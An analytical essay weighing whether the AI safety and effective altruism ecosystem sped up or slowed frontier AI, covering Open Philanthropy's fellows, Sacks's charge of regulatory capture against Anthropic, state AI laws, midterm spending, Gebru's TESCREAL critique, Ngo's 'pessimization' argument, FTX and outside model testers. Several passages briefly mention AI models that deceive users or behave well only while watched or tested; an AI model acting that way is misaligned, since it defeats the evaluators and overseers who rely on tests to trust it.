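In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023) summarised the story as one of covert influence by a funder with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics feared that the network of fellows would shift Congress's attention from near-term risks to long-term ones.

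Much of the dispute concerned the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in government. It started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The worry about conflicts of interest was reasonable, because Open Philanthropy's Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board and was married to Anthropic's president, and Open Philanthropy was helping to supply Congress with advisers on how to regulate both companies.

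The charge of secrecy is weaker. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the programme to donors, points readers to a list of the fellows and their accomplishments. Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s, because legislators have few technical staff. Founders Pledge reports that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. It presents this as a success, though a critic could read it as proof of lasting influence. Neither reading is evidence that a fellow wrote a rule or delayed a product. Andreessen thought people like these would bring too much regulation, while the critics whom Fortune mentions feared the fellows would distract Congress from the regulation it needed.

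### Does Anthropic want rules to protect itself?

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the AI company Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Pietsch (2025) notes in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Pigman (2026) reports in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* that Sacks later accused the company of hiring Democratic-aligned staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda".

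Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Expensive rules can benefit established companies because much of the cost of complying is the same whatever a company's size. If complying costs $2 million a year, that is 20% of revenue for a start-up that brings in $10 million, but 0.02% for a company that brings in $10 billion. Accelerationists also argue that talk of extinction gives large companies an excuse not to release open models, which would help their competitors.

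Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company, and Dario Amodei published a rebuttal, as Nolan (2025) describes in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Amodei has since written that rules should "avoid collateral damage" and "be as simple as possible". He would start with transparency requirements and add stronger rules only as evidence of particular dangers accumulates.

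Anthropic received much of its early money from people in the ecosystem, but it isn't one of the ecosystem's institutions. Even if Sacks were right about Anthropic's motives, that would be little evidence about METR or MIRI.

### What the rules require

The most demanding American proposal from this side was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill written by state senator Scott Wiener and co-sponsored by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. It would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to follow safety plans, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it. Anthropic gave it cautious support after amendments. Opponents feared that the threat of lawsuits would stop companies releasing models that anyone can download. This was the best argument that such a law could weaken competition, because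 many start-ups build on those models, including start-ups that the bill exempted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting partly that it covered only the largest models.

Wiener's next bill, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires much less. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, New York's RAISE Act similarly requires frontier companies to publish information about their safety protocols and disclose breaches. Vox reports that Anthropic helped write both laws and has defended them.

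These duties seem unlikely to delay a cancer drug or bankrupt a small company. They have also had little time to do either, since the New York law doesn't take effect until January 2027. The best-known delays to AI products have other causes. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, and Apple kept its AI features out of the European Union for a time in 2024, citing a competition law. But critics are right that some damage would be hard to detect, such as founders deciding not to start companies.

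Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's part in state regulation. States had passed one AI law by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, according to *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), a study of reports by 18 states' AI committees. The laws that Anthropic helped write came later. The committees don't seem to have been frightened into action either. *Regulating AI* found that their reports stress AI's benefits more than its risks, which they tend to treat briefly.

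Established companies also haven't behaved as though the rules protected them. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm have paid for a campaign against state regulation, and that Meta has set aside $65 million for state elections. Anthropic could still benefit from the rules. It already published safety plans and tested its models, so a law requiring both costs it less than a competitor that does neither. But it has not captured the federal government. In early 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so the Trump administration forbade other government contractors to do business with it.

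Limits on selling advanced chips to China are a better example of a policy meant to hold competitors back. Effective altruists and national security hawks have both tended to support them, the Washington Examiner reports, and Amodei has lobbied senators for a ban on exporting Nvidia's most powerful chips. The limits raise costs for Chinese AI companies, which compete with Anthropic. But American officials had military reasons for the limits and would very likely have imposed some without encouragement from effective altruists.

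### The fight moves to elections

In 2025 opponents of state AI regulation tried to have Congress override it. Senator Ted Cruz wanted a provision to do this in a large budget bill, but Congress removed it after members of both parties resisted. Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* describes this defeat and the Trump executive order that followed, which told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over "onerous" AI laws. Accelerationists argue that obeying fifty sets of rules would be wasteful, which is a fair point about any national industry. Their opponents suspect that a single national standard would be very weak.

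Both sides then turned to the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Brockman, Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival fund, Public First Action, in February 2026, and its donations had reached $40 million by September. The two groups spent most heavily on the Manhattan congressional race of Alex Bores, the author of the RAISE Act. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir. He lost the Democratic primary in June, although Public First had spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future had spent only $8 million opposing him.

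Public First did better in November, when it spent over $63 million and ten of its 17 candidates won, including Wiener, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates won, but many of them were in safe seats, so its higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, a group that wants less money in politics, told The New Republic that he would rather neither fund existed, but was glad that some of the money supported regulation. Public First's spending makes it harder to describe AI safety as a movement of outsiders, because the group's largest known donor builds frontier AI.

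### The case for smaller systems

Timnit Gebru objects to that closeness between AI safety and the companies, among other things. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she refused to take her name off a paper about the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, but Google says she resigned, according to *Time*. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In a late 2022 *Wired* article, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, she argued that the movement's influence on AI research was creating a race to develop harmful systems.

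Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the argument in a 2024 paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism (the hope of improving people through technology), extropianism and singularitarianism (two related movements with high hopes for intelligent machines), cosmism (the hope that minds will spread through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* says that the motivation for building AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive among the people building it.

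Gebru and Torres, as Jaiswal summarises them in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), argue that engineers can test a system only if they know what it is for. Engineers can list the users, inputs and possible mistakes of a tool that reads chest X-rays, but not those of a system meant to do everything, so nobody can design adequate tests for it. Gebru and Torres add that such a system needs enormous quantities of data and energy, and that marginalised groups suffer much of the resulting harm. In their view, companies escape blame for the harm they are already doing by describing the project as a matter of safety. They want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems".

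The argument about testing is the most persuasive part, and it does not depend on the history. Many people who worry about extinction would agree with it, because they fear a system that behaves well in every test and badly afterwards. MIRI's campaign to halt the race to superintelligence would rule out the same systems that Gebru wants nobody to build. But what eugenicists once believed can't show that a very capable system would stay under human control.

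The bundle is also too broad to help much in judging particular institutions. Jaiswal lists Moskovitz and Tallinn among its billionaires alongside Andreessen, who has called the idea of existential risk an enemy and helped pay for a campaign against the laws that safety advocates support. Torres replies that the two camps' visions of the future are nearly identical. That may be true, but a donor deciding whether to support METR needs to know about its actual work.

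### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* urged people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't answer the complaint that attention is limited.

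*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested that complaint on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophic headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the second experiment, people who read those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. The effect did not appear in the larger third experiment.

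This is good evidence of how a few headlines affect opinion, but it can't show how a decade of grants and advice affects a research field or a legislature.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported in the case of legislatures. It cites Newsom, who rejected a bill about catastrophic risk while still acting on present problems. It concedes that the two concerns can require different measures. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to keep a powerful system under control. Manny Rutinel, one of the winning candidates Public First supported in 2026, helped write Colorado's law on discrimination by automated systems.

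The effect on researchers is more uncertain. *Whose Safety?* (2026) surveyed 2,182 AI safety papers and found that none named Black communities and 37% mentioned no harm at all. Most described what a model does, such as answering a forbidden question, without saying who suffers. The survey also found that documented harms to Black people in hiring, health and speech recognition usually appear as "bias" in papers on AI ethics, so part of the gap results from how researchers label their work. *Whose Safety?* treats this labeling as the problem, because it decides whose injuries count as a matter of safety. But only 28 of the papers, or 1.3%, dealt with catastrophic risk, so even if present harms are missing from the field, research on extinction has not replaced them.

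*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds that AI safety and AI ethics researchers work in separate silos, with some safety researchers complaining that ethicists' recommendations are too hard to turn into working code. The two fields also rely on partly different donors. DAIR began with money from large foundations such as MacArthur and Ford, and there is no reason to think that Moskovitz would have funded it if he had not been worried about extinction. Ethics has more plausibly lost talent to safety. 80,000 Hours spent years directing gifted graduates to OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of them might otherwise have studied discrimination, though many would have built AI anyway or worked on malaria. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) suggests joint doctoral programmes and shared teams for testing models, which would let some researchers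 work in both fields.

### Which of the charges can be true together?

Insiders say the ecosystem sped AI up, accelerationists say it slows AI down, and Gebru says it favours the wrong AI. All of them could be right about particular institutions, but judging the ecosystem's overall effect on the pace of one technology requires adding the institutions' effects together. If, for example, its researchers and donors brought frontier models forward by twelve months and its campaigners delayed them by one, the models would arrive eleven months early. The accelerationists would then be right about the campaigners but wrong about the ecosystem. If the campaigners instead caused thirteen months of delay, the models would arrive a month late, and the insiders would be wrong about the total effect. Delays to other technologies, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool, should be counted separately.

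On balance, the ecosystem has very probably sped up frontier AI so far, because the laws it helped to pass mostly require disclosure, and no delay traced to them comes close to the months or years that its researchers and money may have saved. By Andreessen's own reasoning, then, the ecosystem has saved lives. He can still object to what its campaigners want next, and if the calls in 2026 to slow frontier AI lead to binding limits, the net effect could become a delay.

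Gebru's position is easier to combine with the insiders'. They agree that the ecosystem encouraged a race to build general systems, but disagree about why the race is bad. Gebru also shares a complaint with the accelerationists, that talk of extinction helps a few large companies gather power. But she thinks such talk lets companies escape accountability, while Sacks thinks it burdens them with too much. They could both be right if companies now had to publish plans for preventing a bioweapon but faced fewer questions about whom their products harm. Newsom's attention to present problems is some evidence that companies don't face fewer of those questions.

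## How could people trying to prevent harm end up causing it?

If the ecosystem has sped up frontier AI, then some of the people most afraid of the technology helped bring it about sooner. Ngo, who knows many of them, doesn't believe the simple explanation that they wanted money or fame all along. In *What just happened?* he writes that alignment researchers think about their effect on the world more earnestly than any other community of similar size, so he needs an explanation that assumes they were sincere.

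### Pessimization

Ngo formed the word "pessimization" by analogy with optimization. Just as an engineer can optimize an engine without making it perfect, a group can pessimize its goal without reaching the worst possible result.

Whether "pessimize" describes the ecosystem's effect depends on what one compares it with. Suppose, using invented figures, that researchers have solved 20% of the alignment problem by the time AI reaches a certain level of capability. They would have solved 10% without the ecosystem, and 40% if everyone worried about safety had refused to work on capabilities. A commenter on *What just happened?* argued that to pessimize something should mean leaving it worse than if you had done nothing, and 20% is better than 10%. He wrote that nobody would say effective altruists pessimized animal welfare just because animals would be better off if the people working on AI had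 worked on farming. Another commenter agreed that the community had probably not made alignment worse in that sense, but thought it had done worse than if it had taken an obvious alternative, such as staying out of the companies.

Falling short of 40% is a failure, but not the opposite of the goal. "Opposite" fits better if the goal was to keep capabilities from advancing faster than alignment, because the ecosystem's researchers contributed so much to capabilities.

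Ngo mainly concludes that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend shouldn't be trusted with power. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether faster AI has been bad. When a commenter objected that Ngo couldn't call the field discredited without measuring the harm, he replied that the amount of rationalization behind its work on capabilities had discredited it. He therefore doesn't have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, but he does have to show that people were rationalizing and not just mistaken.

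### Arguments that nobody can check

Ngo thinks the trouble starts with reasoning about small effects. An AI company offers a researcher interesting, well-paid work, and she asks how the world would differ if she refused. Nobody can observe that world, so several answers are defensible, and she settles on one that lets her accept. Her colleagues use the same kind of argument about their own jobs, so they don't challenge hers.

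The safety argument for a piece of work gets weaker with each step between the work and the problem it is supposed to solve. Christiano worked on RLHF to prepare for better methods of oversight, and Amodei enlarged language models partly to have models worth training with RLHF. If each step has an even chance of leading to the next, RLHF has a 50% chance of helping with oversight, and the larger model has a 25% chance. But the larger model is more capable as soon as OpenAI has trained it, whether or not the later steps succeed.

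Ngo compares this reasoning to that of an investor who thinks the market is in a bubble and plans to sell just before it bursts. The investor may be right about the bubble, but his buying makes it bigger, and many others have the same plan.

Irving led DeepMind's turn to language models and later joined the British government's AI Security Institute. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he says that technical safety work at the companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He had hoped the benefits would outweigh the risks, and still thinks the arguments for this are correct in many cases, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day." His account shows that someone can go on acting on an argument that makes him uncomfortable, though it isn't a confession of bad faith.

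Honest disagreement could explain much of the same behaviour. Someone who expects AI systems to do nine-tenths of alignment work will worry less about making them more capable. So will someone who cares more about how good the future is than about the chance that people survive to see it. A commenter reminded Ngo that Yudkowsky, who had no job at OpenAI to justify, had praised an early OpenAI paper on using RLHF to train models to summarize text. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers had measured how far they could push the method before it broke down. Ngo replied that this moved him a little towards thinking the research had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight, rather than one that had gone wrong predictably.

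### Why so few people objected

Weak arguments do less damage when people criticize them publicly. Ngo blames "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" for how rarely this happened, and his best-documented example is his own behavior. While writing *What just happened?* he reread one of the few early discussions of whether people in alignment should criticize the AI companies, a LessWrong post by the researcher Adam Shimi. He found that he had strongly downvoted it, which made it less visible. He thinks he was scared of alienating OpenAI. He also looked for criticism of OpenAI that Christiano had published while working there, and found only praise for its safety team. Ngo adds that he and most of his colleagues did no better.

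Employees also stay silent for more ordinary reasons. Hardly anyone in any industry criticizes an employer in public, as Ngo acknowledges. Until 2024 OpenAI also asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, refused. Neither reason explains why people outside the company kept quiet. Some of them disagreed with its critics, and some of the reasons commenters gave in answering Hoffman in 2017 were good.

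Deference has a similar effect, even when nobody is afraid. Newcomers can't judge most alignment research for themselves, so they go by whom others respect. One former recruiter has written that he spent years finding people for a secret research programme without knowing enough to tell whether it was any good. He trusted a colleague, who trusted Yudkowsky. If 20 people endorse a project and 15 of them rely on the same senior researcher, the project has at most six independent endorsements.

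*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes an ethnography of the field by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described a close-knit community that relies heavily on trust and reputation, has an outsized influence on policy, and risks becoming a monoculture in which everyone makes the same mistakes. Many young academic fields would fit that description, but AI safety is unusual in how heavily it depends on one funder. In 2017, that funder relied partly on OpenAI's own researchers when it decided to support OpenAI. Ngo has said that he is less concerned about the number of funders than about the dominant funder's strong agenda, which conflicted with the agenda of the field's founders. If he is right, adding another large donor with the same advisers would change little.

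Sometimes people copy research without understanding it. A commenter on *What just happened?* says this happened with AI control. Redwood took up the subject for reasons specific to its skills and the time. Junior researchers followed without knowing those reasons, and he thinks many of them wasted their time. Small grants and training programmes pushed them to start building on about the third day, when they might have done better to read for six weeks and then spend two writing proposals. He thinks nobody wants to be in charge of AI safety, so the juniors imitate the most respected people, who are busy with their own research. He doesn't blame fear or greed. He wondered whether a dozen of the groups should merge under one director. The director could tell researchers what to work on, but they would then all defer to the same person.

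### No reward for staying out

Jan Kulveit, whose Prague group decided not to pursue an idea that might have made AI more capable, thinks Ngo underestimates how hard his advice is to follow. People get almost no credit for what they decide not to do. His example is Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for his integrity. Much like Ngo, Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, left on principle, and then found that his fame as a former insider helped him warn people. Kulveit argues that someone with more foresight would never have joined, and nobody would have heard of him.

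Kulveit argues that people rarely decide to do something dangerous for money. Instead, their beliefs shift until the well-paid job looks harmless or even helpful. He says intelligence doesn't protect them, because clever people find cleverer justifications. He thinks he knows a few dozen people who can resist this without damaging themselves, and regards repeated self-sacrifice as too much to ask of everyone else. Another commenter, who believes he could earn ten times as much by working on capabilities, found this baffling because he would much rather not die.

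The evidence on rewards is mixed. Habryka says that in his part of the community, taking a job at an AI company badly damages someone's reputation. Others see former company staff getting most of the invitations to speak. Kulveit says that his own group, after early trouble with money, has had more funding since 2026 and is growing reasonably fast. Christiano and his colleague Jacob Hilton left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center, a small organisation that works on theory, which people chasing prestige would not be expected to do. Ngo answers that people get most of the prestige a famous company can offer in a few years, so they lose little prestige by leaving after that. That may be true, but if the theory that people are chasing prestige fits both joining and leaving, careers alone can't test it.

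### Influence before a plan

People who believe a catastrophe is coming but don't know how to prevent it can still gather money, recruits and government posts, which will probably be useful whatever the solution turns out to be. The danger is that they get better at gaining influence than at deciding how to use it, and then follow whoever seems to have a plan.

One participant in the ecosystem recalls worrying, between about 2018 and 2021, that effective altruists were trying to get into positions of power when he knew of no policy that he thought would help once they were there. He would have minded less if they had said openly that they were carrying out the first half of a plan and leaving the second half for later. But he now thinks he made an important mistake in not expecting AI to alarm enough people to change what governments would consider. When that happened, someone already working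 in government could be useful, so gathering influence early may have been a sensible response to not knowing what would come.

Seeking power also has a downside that insiders overlook. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to increase its power significantly, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, favours people who share its worries when hiring and making grants, recruits students and tries to keep some research secret. Ngo thinks it does this more than most advocacy groups because its members judge actions by their consequences, feel that time is short and focus on elites.

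Outsiders can't see a group's motives, and a selfish group would do many of the same things as a well-meaning one. People who want power nearly always have fine reasons for it, so it is useful to resist them by habit, without weighing each reason. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* warns of a loop for people who set out to "ensure" that AI goes well. They try to control others who might spoil their plan, and when the others resist, they become more worried and seek more control. Ngo wrote the piece while working at OpenAI, and a reader complained that he ignored how much more power OpenAI was seeking. He had mentioned that AI companies also seek power, but thought the public already knew this.

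AI ethics researchers have reacted roughly as you would expect from Ngo's argument. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) records their complaint that alignment research is elitist, and that elites worry about extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". In another example, Bankman-Fried's political fund spent over $10 million in 2022 supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist running for Congress in Oregon. Flynn's rivals attacked the outside money, and he got about half as many votes as the winner in the Democratic primary.

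A later LessWrong reviewer gave Ngo's post a score of zero because he thought American politics would have polarized the issue however modestly the community behaved. The campaign AI investors and executives funded against Alex Bores also counts against Ngo's explanation, because Bores sought power in the ordinary way, by running for office. Ngo's argument therefore explains suspicion from academics and journalists better than opposition from people with money at stake.

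### Did effective altruists mistake altruism for integrity?

Ngo also thinks effective altruists treat charitable donations and personal sacrifices, such as veganism, as evidence that someone can be trusted. He says Bankman-Fried showed dramatically that altruism and integrity are different. The collapse of Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, is a good test of Ngo's view because courts, lawyers and journalists have examined who knew what.

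Bankman-Fried was a vegan who drove a Toyota Corolla and promised to give away nearly everything he earned. In November 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy. Three senior colleagues who had pleaded guilty testified that his trading firm, Alameda Research, had taken billions of dollars of FTX customers' money. Two of them, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, were effective altruists, so some people in the movement did know about the fraud, but they worked for him. Ellison told the court that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted that philosophy.

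There is no such evidence about the movement's institutions. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate, and said in *EV updates* that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew of the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish the full report, so outsiders have to rely on its summary.

Several leaders of effective altruism knew that former colleagues considered Bankman-Fried dishonest. *Time* reported in 2023 that former Alameda employees had begun warning leaders in 2018, and that William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, was among them. The employees had complained about Bankman-Fried's character and his carelessness with money, but they told *Time* that they hadn't foreseen a fraud on that scale.

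In March 2022 MacAskill offered to put Bankman-Fried in touch with Musk, who was thinking about buying Twitter. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried. MacAskill said he very much did and that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to making humanity's long-term future go well. This is almost exactly the mistake Ngo describes, because MacAskill responded to a question about Bankman-Fried's reliability by describing his aims.

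Bankman-Fried also fooled people who had no interest in his ethics. FTX raised about $1.8 billion from investors, including venture capital firms and a Canadian pension fund, whose staff were paid to vet investments. This makes the leaders' failure more forgivable, but it doesn't explain why MacAskill, who had heard the warnings, still vouched for him. MacAskill may have trusted a generous man too easily, and he may also have been slow to think badly of one of the movement's largest donors. We can't tell from the FTX case which mattered more, because Bankman-Fried's generosity also gave him power over the people judging him.

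### Bad strategists, or a harder problem?

Wei Dai thinks Ngo overemphasizes power and prestige, and that people are very bad at strategy and philosophy, including those with little to gain. His main example is MIRI, whose clear thinking Ngo admires. Around 2013 MIRI planned to build a friendly superintelligence itself, with a small team that might have included only one philosopher, and Dai doesn't recall MIRI clearly dropping the plan until years later. His own scepticism has served him well, leading him to criticize that plan when most of LessWrong supported it and later to turn down a chance to invest in Anthropic.

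Ngo doubts that this is a fair summary of what MIRI was doing. He also says MIRI's plan was the kind that does little harm if it fails, because it began with understanding the theory rather than spending heavily on systems nobody understood. MIRI didn't find the theory, so it had nothing to build. OpenAI's safety researchers didn't get the theory they hoped for either, but by then their methods had helped to produce ChatGPT. So even if Dai is right that bad strategy is everywhere, the damage it does depends on how much money and computing power the people following it have.

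A reader of Ngo's earlier work proposed a simpler explanation, that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI was weak. If 50 people work on each, and each person produces five units of progress a year on capabilities but only one on alignment, then in a year capabilities advance by 250 units and alignment by 50, even if nobody is biased or afraid. The reader added that warning the world about powerful AI will inevitably make some people want to build it first. If this fully explains the harm, there may have been no better strategy, and so no mistake to explain.

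This explains the lopsided results well, but not why people presented work on products as alignment research, or why so few of their colleagues objected. People could also see early on that capabilities were easier, and Kulveit's group responded by doing less.

### Telling the explanations apart

If people are merely bad at strategy, some of their mistakes should lose them money and standing, but if incentives bend their judgement, most of their mistakes should benefit them. If ten independent mistakes were each equally likely to help or hurt the people who made them, the chance that at least nine would bring those people money or influence is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. Nobody has drawn up a list of mistakes to test this, and choosing them would need care. MIRI's plan would support Dai's explanation, and the enthusiasm for enlarging language models would support Kulveit's.

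| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalized arguments about small effects | People find new reasons for the same work when the old ones fail | Writing down in advance what would change one's mind |
| Fear of criticizing allies | Anonymous opinions much harsher than public ones | Secure funding for critics |
| Deference | Many endorsements that trace back to a few people | Funders with different advisers |
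| Career rewards | Beliefs that shift after people take jobs | Money and recognition for people who stay out |
| Influence before a plan | Officials who can't name a policy they want | Choosing policies before seeking posts |
| Poor strategic judgement | Mistakes that cost people as often as they pay | Smaller bets that are easy to reverse |
| Capabilities are easier | Little progress on alignment even among independent groups | Slowing AI down, or doing less |

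The remedies address different problems, and some would make another problem worse. Paying people to stay out of AI companies would help if careers distort their beliefs, but if Dai is right, it would mostly fund a greater variety of bad plans. A respected leader could stop junior researchers from copying work they don't understand, but would also make it riskier to criticize whoever is in charge. If capabilities research is easier than alignment research, better habits of argument won't change the result much, because even honest, independent researchers who work on both will make more progress on capabilities.

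Some of these tests would be easy to run. Researchers could record what they think of a company before they apply for a job there, and again two years later. If those who were hired had become much friendlier to the company than equally qualified people who were turned down, that would be good evidence for Kulveit's claim, though new employees also learn things about a company that outsiders can't see.

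## What good have they done, and can it be weighed against the harm?

Ngo may be right that many alignment researchers rationalized their choices, but their work may still have made AI safer. Anyone who calls the ecosystem net-harmful has to subtract that good from the harm. Defenders usually ask whether somebody else would have caused each harm a little later, and they have to ask the same about each benefit.

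### Outside testers

The clearest benefit is that people who don't work for AI companies now test the companies' models. Christiano, whom critics blame for RLHF, helped start the best-known group of these testers. That group, METR, grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which he founded after leaving OpenAI.

Apollo Research, a London non-profit, looks for AI models that deceive the people using them. Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) describes how its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, depended on the ecosystem at nearly every step. In his first week at university in 2015, someone handed him Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for some of his early safety research in 2022, and he then joined MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. He concluded that nobody was testing for the kind of deception that worried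 him most, and started Apollo. His story shows what such programmes can do, but Bergal makes grants for Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, and she picked people whose work she admires, so his case may not be typical.

One sceptic has argued that any company trying to sell a reliable product would do this sort of research anyway. That is convincing for faults customers notice, but less so for a model that behaves well only while someone is watching, because a company can sell such a model for years and has little to gain by announcing the problem.

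The tests are weaker than their prominence suggests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that AI companies and outside evaluators both say the science is far from good enough to ensure that AI systems behave as people intend. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from a test about how a model will act elsewhere. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that nobody has worked out how to test even the simplest systems well. She called testing groups of AI agents "a mess" because it adds so many sources of variation.

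Publishing test results can also speed AI up. A chart showing that models can finish longer and longer tasks is a warning to officials, but it is also evidence to investors that the technology is improving quickly. Publicity about GPT-3 sped up rival companies in this way.

### Officials and company promises

Governments also employ testers, several of whom came from the ecosystem. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* describes. Christiano led the institute's safety work at the time. The institute's British counterpart, where Irving became chief scientist, had already tested an Anthropic model before the model launched that June.

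*Best practices already exist*, by the founder of the training programme ML4Good, calls it "a small miracle" that competent government agencies exist and gives most of the credit to a decade of recruiting and training. The founder reports that about 150 of the programme's roughly 400 alumni work in AI safety, some of them at the British institute and the European Union's AI Office, but he tells readers to discount his figures because the programme is his own.

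Governments would probably have set up some of these bodies anyway after ChatGPT alarmed them. An Australian sceptic observed that his government's statements about its planned institute mostly stress deepfake pornography and jobs, which voters would worry about even without effective altruists. But an institute also needs staff who know how to test a frontier model, and in 2023 few such people worked outside AI companies. The ecosystem probably made the institutes more competent and more interested in severe dangers.

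It had a similar influence on the companies' safety policies. In 2023 METR's staff promoted the idea that a company should say in advance which dangerous abilities in its models would make it add protections or stop. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. Companies would surely have written something about safety without METR, but they had little commercial reason to name the conditions under which they would stop. Companies have since loosened or broken some of these commitments, which reduces the benefit.

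### Public understanding

Films such as *The Terminator* had introduced most people to the idea of murderous machines long before they heard of effective altruism, but films didn't persuade legislators that the danger might arrive during their careers. *Best practices already exist* reports that 39 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control over AI by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. It also says that the number doubles roughly every five and a half months, which can't be true of the whole period. Growing from five members to 39 over some 40 months takes about three doublings, or one every 13 or 14 months.

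Rapid progress in AI would have caused some of this increase by itself. The ecosystem can take more credit for having explanations and proposals ready when politicians became curious. But the same explanations had earlier convinced the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI that powerful AI was worth building, so anyone who counts public understanding as a benefit has to accept that it came with a large harm.

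### Recruits, and who gets the credit for them

Capacity-building means recruiting, training and connecting people to work on AI safety. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving spent over $150 million on it in 2025. She argues that it works because someone who persuades an equally talented friend to join the field can achieve nearly twice as much as they would alone.

Her best evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Without prompting, 60% listed a programme or organisation funded by her team among the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named university groups and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites this survey and attributes some of the field's growth to excitement about language models, but says the field probably would not have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruiting.

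The survey makes it hard to believe that these programmes had no effect. But Coefficient Giving mostly questioned people who had stayed in the field, and people can name a programme as an influence even if they would have done the same thing without it. The respondents also included employees of AI companies. If 80,000 Hours changed their careers, it is responsible for whatever they did to speed up AI as well as whatever they did to make it safer.

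In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone from MATS wrote that the programme's alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. He thought the programme's good would equal its harm at one median safety researcher for every hundred capabilities researchers, though he did not think one for every ten was a crazy estimate. By either estimate, MATS does far more good than harm. But the ratio depends on which jobs count as safety. The alignment researchers who built WebGPT would have counted as safety researchers at the time, and their work became part of ChatGPT.

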